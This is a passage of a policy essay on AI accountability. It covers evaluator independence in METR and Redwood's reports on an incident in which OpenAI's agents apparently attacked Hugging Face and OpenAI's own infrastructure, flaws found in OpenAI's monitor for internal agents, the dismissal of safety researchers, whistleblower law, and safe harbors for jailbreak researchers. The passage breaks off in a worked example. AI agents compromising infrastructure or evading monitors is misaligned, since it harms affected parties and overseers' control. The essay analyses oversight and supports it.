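METR and Redwood wrote that, apart from redactions they noted explicitly, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face attack. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also disclosed that they had worried the report could deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, an influence that no rule on redaction would prevent.

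The researchers published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, explained the limits on their work, and criticised some of those limits in public. One LessWrong reader therefore went too far in concluding that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the researchers also told readers that their relationship with OpenAI had influenced what they wrote, and we can't know which sentences would have been harsher without it.

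METR had faced the same difficulty in an earlier project that assessed several companies. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader commenting on the report pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that companies could leave the project at any time without public notice. The reader also said that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR stood by its conclusions but said future assessments should have clearer standards for what a company must disclose.

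A company that can quietly end an engagement has considerable power over an evaluator, even if it never does so. The evaluator knows that a harsh report may be its last, and the public may not find out why the reports stopped. A contract could reduce this power by requiring the company to announce when it ends an engagement early and allowing the evaluator to give its own account of the reasons. The company could still drop a critic, but it would have a stronger reason not to.

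A narrow scope can protect a company even when nobody pressures the evaluator. OpenAI left most of what the agents did to compromise its own infrastructure out of the investigation, so it didn't need to censor anything about it. Having few evaluators has a similar effect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of them. Those inspectors also work for a regulator, so the bank can't decline to renew their contract.

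METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense for the Hugging Face investigation. That is less than 1% of the commitments of around $71 million that it had raised in six months, as it announced in its *Updates* in August. METR could probably do without OpenAI's money, but it would still need OpenAI to give it access.

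Other evaluators may have closer financial ties. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though a company that has had one such offer might hope for another. Anthropic addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. It requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and receive no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

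Companies still choose their own evaluators. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over reviewers, but this is only a partial check because the Trust is part of the company's own governance. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### What evaluators have published since

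On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of automating AI research. The reviews continue a series that METR began a year earlier, so they may not result from the new access. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February report, METR judged whether Anthropic had given enough information and whether the reasoning was sound, and said whether it agreed with the conclusions. METR relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

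On 22 October METR and Redwood also published a summary of a pilot at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR had found flaws in Anthropic's equivalent systems in March.

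The researchers had deep access to OpenAI's code and documents, but their publication terms were much stricter than those in the later agreements. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers couldn't independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted anything. Withholding some details was reasonable, because a full description of the flaws could have helped an agent or an attacker exploit them, but that would not justify hiding that a redaction had been made. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

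OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was actually using. The evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published. METR could check the fixes in its second monitoring assessment if it and OpenAI agree to include them.

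## Are employees protected when they take safety concerns outside the company?

Outside evaluators can read a company's logs, but they often need an employee to tell them which logs matter. Officials with legal powers have a similar problem. In September 2026, California's attorney general began investigating the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He later complained in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had sent him only a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

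Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats gave this account in a letter that drew on The New York Times' reporting, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They added that OpenAI had left out the warnings when it answered a congressman's earlier questions in August. A watchdog could not have learned any of this from system cards.

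### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack, and Balesni says he also worked on it. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

The dismissals followed an argument about how future models should reason. Current reasoning models write out much of their working in a "chain of thought", which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide this working. Balesni posted it in an internal OpenAI channel and helped write a similar proposal. He says he discussed that version with a board member and a senior executive, then sent it to Greenblatt with OpenAI's permission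 and the company's secrets removed.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction republished by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

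The two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in public. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express (2026), it denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or who received it.

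All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni also says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

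Wang's case seems different. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI retaliated. Some of it favours the company, which had tolerated at least some open criticism. Wang was one of nearly 1,400 people who signed the letter on slowing down, and Korbak had recently written on social media that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. But OpenAI has given no details that would let anyone test its explanation, and the researchers say their contacts with outsiders were partly authorised and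 partly their job. Mowshowitz points out that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish them. That would not have stopped OpenAI from giving the researchers a written explanation in private, which they say they never received.

The dismissals may frighten other employees whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible, because someone who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are still safe.

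On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its oversight and advisory bodies, as Financial Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the main recommendations.

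The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI three weeks later. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also wanted chief executive Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave a deadline of 13 November.

Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR on 16 November. The agreements it announced that day clarified some of the rules on staff contact but did not make them more permissive.

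### California's protection

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or using a policy or contract to prevent them. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and killing someone. Safety researchers like Korbak and Balesni would have a good claim to this status. A contractor would not, and an engineer who maintained the servers and happened to notice that monitoring had stopped probably would not either.

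The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an employee can report a broken safety promise as a suspected violation of the law.

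Protection depends on who receives the disclosure as well as what it contains. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells a private evaluator about a safety concern. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for something he told METR, the law would not help him, even if he had described a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR, which might help him argue that its stated reason for dismissing him was a pretext, but that assignment would not make METR a protected recipient. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in general, so it could help the server engineer, but it too protects only reports made to public bodies or within the company.

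The researchers might have a better case based on what they said inside OpenAI. If a covered employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI would need much more than a general reference to broken trust. But the researchers would first have to show that their warnings were protected, and a court might decide that concern about a less readable type of model was too general to identify a specific and substantial danger.

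An employee who has suffered retaliation can sue, ask the court for an early order to stop it, and recover legal fees if the case succeeds. To make lawsuits less necessary, SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made a report every month, and give officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter. Employers must also tell staff about their rights each year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The quarterly summaries could be valuable because they would make it harder for directors to claim later that they hadn't been told about a concern.

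### Europe's wider protection

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a much wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to people who report breaches of that act. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report a breach that has not happened yet but is likely to. However, the conduct they report must break the law or defeat its purpose, so the directive would not generally cover an employee who objected when a company lawfully weakened its safety framework.

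An employee may report within the company or go straight to the authorities. Reports about developers of general-purpose models would naturally go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on those models. The office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025 and accepts anonymous reports.

Unlike California, the EU also protects some people who go public. They can do so if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

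Reporting a concern to METR in confidence does not fit any of these routes, because METR is not a public authority and a private conversation does not put information in the public domain. Oddly, an employee in Paris who went to a newspaper after the AI Office had ignored her report could keep her protection, while a colleague who asked METR for a second opinion in private would have none under the directive. National laws can give more protection, since the directive sets only a minimum.

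A developer could fill this gap itself by appointing an evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, since the directive allows employers to give that job to an outside organisation. This would make the evaluator a proper recipient of reports. The evaluator would need separate terms for handling them, because an employee's confidential complaint is very different from an ordinary research finding.

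Under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employer that dismisses someone after a protected report must prove that it had other, justified grounds. Member states must provide remedies, and a contract cannot waive the employee's rights. It is less clear how much this would help someone employed in California, because the directive works through the laws of EU member states.

### The federal bill

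Congress has been considering a broader law since May 2025, when Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and would not be limited to the largest developers.

The bill would protect reports of three kinds of problem: a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a violation of federal law connected with AI, and a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category matters most for voluntary norms because it applies even if the employer has broken no law. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the employee would need only to act in good faith, not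 to prove a violation.

An employee could take such a report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. The bill would also protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the authority to act, so the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring might have been protected as soon as they spoke. But like California's law, the bill does not cover reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR.

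Its remedies are stronger than California's. A worker would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back with full seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

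None of this is law yet. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That won't necessarily hurt the bill, which has support from both parties, but the new committee leaders will have their own priorities.

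### What employees asked for in 2024

Many of these ideas go back to a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left the company in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He risked nearly $2 million in equity before OpenAI backed down, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

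That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection because it covers reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to make four promises, which governments and companies have since adopted unevenly.

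| What the letter asked companies to do | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity | OpenAI had already given up this power over equity. Anthropic promised in its safety policy that non-disparagement agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns |
| Provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | SB 53 requires an anonymous internal route at large developers, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. Neither provides a route to an independent organisation |
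| Let staff raise concerns with the public and those same bodies, provided they protect trade secrets | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR, apart from certain categories. OpenAI says it supports open debate, but limits which staff its evaluators can speak to |
| Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | EU law gives some protection if the information concerns a breach of the AI Act. SB 53 and the federal bill do not cover publication |

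The request for an independent organisation was sensible because regulators may lack the expertise to judge whether a test result is alarming, and an internal manager may have a reason to play it down. An evaluator could tell an employee that the result was harmless or help explain why it was not. Two years later, employees at some companies can contact evaluators more easily, but none of the three laws protects employees who do so on their own initiative.

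Companies have also written their own reporting procedures. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, and its Preparedness Framework lets employees use that policy to report possible violations of the framework. Anthropic has a similar procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The EU's code of practice encourages signatories to publish their whistleblowing policies and remind staff of them every year.

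A published policy shows outsiders whom an employee can contact, what anonymity the company offers and whether it forbids retaliation, but not how the company responds to an unwelcome report. Even when an employee uses an anonymous channel, a detailed report may be enough to identify them, for example if only four people know about the failed test it describes.

### The employer's case

Developers have good reasons to control what their staff tell outsiders. The design of a leading model may be worth a great deal to competitors, and describing a weakness in its security could help a thief steal it. Even Anthropic withholds details of model architecture from METR because it considers the risk of a leak too high.

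This is difficult for an employee who thinks a new architecture is dangerous, because explaining why it would make a model harder to monitor may require describing how it works. Balesni says he avoided the problem by removing the secret parts, but an employer could reasonably worry that an expert reader could still work them out from what was left.

Motive doesn't reliably separate a warning from a leak either. A sincere employee can disclose more than necessary, and one who wants to help a competitor can claim to be worried about safety. The employer may have to decide quickly, with little evidence. Disappearing messages make this harder by destroying the record that could show who was telling the truth. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they protect people if a phone is stolen. In this case, they may also have destroyed evidence that would have cleared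 the researchers.

In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says the allegation was a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. A company that both defines and investigates leaks can punish a critic in the same way as a careless employee.

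American law gives employees some protection when their reports reveal trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This keeps the secret from competitors while preventing the employer from using confidentiality to suppress the report.

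Legislators could extend this approach to a short list of approved evaluators. An employee could then show an evaluator evidence of a serious danger, the evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and both would keep a record in case of a dispute. Companies might object that a small nonprofit is easier to hack than a government agency, and that its staff may later work for a rival. These are fair reasons to require good security and a cooling-off period from any organisation on the list, but weaker reasons to exclude evaluators, since OpenAI and Anthropic already trust METR with some of their most sensitive systems.

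## When do outside researchers and critics need a protected channel?

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request it should refuse. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

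Barton-Cooper's problem was that nobody answered him. He doesn't report any punishment from xAI, although tests like his usually break a developer's terms. Other outsiders have lost their accounts or received legal demands for their private messages, and an answer would not have helped them much.

A reporting channel can keep information confidential, protect its user from reprisal, or oblige the company to answer, and many do only one of these. A channel is protected only if it shields the user from reprisal, whether by law, contract or published policy. Confidentiality may serve the company more than the researcher. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms require secrecy even about flaws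 it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Researchers who join can test without much fear, but they may not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

### What a developer can do to an outsider

A company's simplest reprisal against a researcher is to close their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted images. He got no warning or explanation, and the lost subscriptions quickly cost him hundreds of dollars. Southen is one of the paper's authors, so this is partly a first-hand complaint, but he and Gary Marcus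 had also published the images the model produced.

Most researchers lose more than the subscription when their account is suspended, because they need the same account for their other work. Longpre and colleagues say some researchers respond by choosing safer subjects, such as studying text instead of images or tool use. They gathered these reports informally from colleagues and note that the sample leaves out anyone who had already been deterred.

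Companies can also sue testers for breach of contract if they break the terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows civil suits over access without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who types clever prompts into a chatbot. The Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people don't exceed their authorised access by obtaining information they are entitled to, even if they use it for a forbidden purpose. But a researcher may have to pay a lawyer to establish that the ruling covers their work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

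A developer can end or decline to renew an outsider's contract, which is the main risk for evaluators. Licences can have a similar effect. Meta's licence for Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

A company involved in a lawsuit can demand documents from people who are not parties to it. OpenAI did this to several of its critics in 2025.

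### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or loss of access if they meet set conditions. Several AI companies already had one in 2024, but mostly for traditional security research, such as finding a way into another user's account. Research that got a model to produce hate speech or weapons advice was usually not covered. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to protect research into any model behaviour that their usage policies prohibit, and to make two commitments.

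Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued, the company would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, stop if they encountered private data, and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

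The technical safe harbor deals with accounts, since a company can honour a promise not to sue and still lock a researcher out. The difficulty is that a good researcher and a criminal may type exactly the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart:

- Before the research, a university or nonprofit that the company trusts could authorise its own researchers. It would give them traceable keys to the model and be responsible for any misuse.
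- After a suspension, the company could compare the account with a plan that the researcher had registered in advance. A researcher who was still locked out could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days.

Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A company has an interest in denying good faith when a finding embarrasses it, so researchers would be least sure of protection when they had found something serious. They also have to decide whether to run a test before they know what it will show, and a promise that the company can interpret afterwards gives them little assurance.

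Under the proposal, good faith would depend mostly on conduct, such as whether the researcher reported the flaw and waited before publishing, rather than on motive, which outsiders can hardly judge. The company would still supply much of the evidence, because it has the logs, but a court or independent reviewer could examine that evidence and reach a different conclusion from the company's.

The proposal can't fully protect researchers, because a company can waive its own claims but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Some generated images are illegal whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to give guidance and, where appropriate, protection of their own. The US Department of Justice set a partial precedent in 2022, when it announced that it would no longer bring charges under the hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop.

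### What companies have adopted since

After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" before publication, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Other companies kept the older approach. IBM (2025), for example, protects "Good Faith Security Research", which it defines as testing or investigating a security flaw or vulnerability. A researcher who got an IBM model to give dangerous medical advice would have trouble fitting that definition.

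In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. According to HackerOne (2026), organisations that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers whom third parties sue. This covers much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal. But it applies only to companies that adopt it and only to systems they own or control, and HackerOne did not name any adopters when it announced the standard.

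It is also unclear who would settle a dispute about good faith. In HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guidance for the security version refers both sides to common best practices if they disagree. This is better than leaving the decision to the company alone, but the guidance doesn't name anyone to apply those practices.

Other researchers have focused on what happens to a report after someone sends it. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues from Stanford, MIT and other institutions proposed a standard report form, safe harbors for the people who fill it in, and a central body to pass reports on. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that a central body would help because flaws are often "transferable", so a weakness in one model also exists in others. Longpre said that people at the time either emailed a developer and heard no more about it or shamed the company on social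 media.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems. The team built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that produces one report for several recipients. At its release in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the tool as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

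Researchers who find jailbreaks still often have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google told users to use the reporting buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so both authors have a professional interest in better channels. They also have unusually good contacts, which they sometimes had to use to find the right team.

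The best channel Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe is Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone may submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They may also tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set this up after the US government reportedly cut off access to its model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak of this kind. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with biological and chemical weapons still requires secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. They may be right, but Anthropic also has a reason to be stricter about instructions for a pathogen, because they are harder to make harmless than a software flaw.

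Researchers have also sought an exemption from section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans bypassing technical locks. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research into bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, did not grant it. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would therefore not have restored an account that a company had closed, which is a good argument for the technical safe harbor.

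All of these channels are for reporting flaws in a model or product. None is designed for complaints that a company broke its safety framework, so they would have been little use to the Midas Project when it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits said the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation.

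Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in August, one addressed to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, the California safety bill he was working on. He kept quiet about the subpoena until the governor had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it.

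The Midas Project organised an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, about OpenAI's restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reports that OpenAI then sent the group a 15-page subpoena and sent another to its founder, Tyler Johnston. In an interview covered by Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston said OpenAI asked for the name of every former employee the group had spoken to, what was said, and the group's contacts with congressional offices and potential investors. He also said that insurance brokers later refused to cover the group because of the publicity.

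OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied any intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his explanation that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Kwon said using a sheriff was standard procedure and OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to make the bill consistent with other standards. Kwon found it suspicious that the Midas Project had appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston answered that the group was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk, and would have said so if OpenAI had asked.

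OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode about Musk, because Encode had submitted a court brief supporting his request to block the restructuring. A company is entitled to find out whether its opponent is paying for apparently independent criticism. But OpenAI could have learned that from a narrow request about funding, starting with Musk, who was already a party to the case. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill or Johnston's conversations with former employees.

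The demand for those conversations matters most for outside challenges because watchdogs depend on insiders. An insider who learns that a company can demand a watchdog's notes may decide not to talk, whether or not OpenAI meant to frighten anyone.

Many American states have laws to curb strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs, which plaintiffs file more to burden a critic than to win. In California, people sued over speech on a public issue can ask the court to strike the claim early. Most other steps in the case, including demands for documents, stop while the court decides. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win. If it can't, the case ends and the plaintiff usually pays the critic's legal costs.

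This would help a critic whom a company sued for defamation, and it can also help a researcher. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, Musk's social media company, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts to study hate speech on the site. X mainly claimed breach of contract, but the judge concluded that it was punishing the group for its speech. X appealed the ruling.

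However, the California law applies to legal claims, and OpenAI had made no claim against Calvin or Johnston. People who receive a subpoena in a federal case have to use the ordinary rules, which let them object or ask the judge to narrow or cancel the demand because it imposes an undue burden. Advocacy groups can sometimes also argue that the Constitution protects their internal communications. Judges do limit these demands. In August 2025, a magistrate judge in the Musk case temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). But a small nonprofit needs a lawyer to object, and it does not automatically recover the cost if it wins. Federal courts in California also don't apply the state's law to federal claims, so it would not defeat a suit under the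 federal hacking law.

### Evidence from fraud and software

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The people formally responsible for finding fraud often did not find it. Auditors exposed 10% of the cases and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%, compared with 17% for employees and 13% for the media.

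Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Financial rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to come forward. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

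These figures include only frauds that were discovered, and a broken safety promise rarely produces money to share with the person who reports it. Still, the study is a reason not to rely on official inspectors alone. It also suggests that protection from reprisal may not be enough, because protection alone gives people no particular reason to go to the trouble of reporting.

Software security is a closer comparison. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells a product's maker about a flaw, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between researchers and companies since 1988. It normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the company, whether or not a fix is ready.

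The deadline puts pressure on the company even if no one enforces a duty to answer. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. A bounty agreement that requires permanent secrecy removes this pressure. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

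Jailbreaks don't fit this system perfectly. Google says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and publishing an unfixed method for getting weapons advice could be very dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, a researcher could publish the date of the report and the company's response while keeping the method secret.

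### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher is deciding whether to test a popular chatbot for a dangerous jailbreak. The work would cost her $2,500 in time. She would gain professional credit worth $4,000, and because she cares about the problem, a fix would be worth another $5,000 to her. The company has a 30% chance of fixing what she reports.

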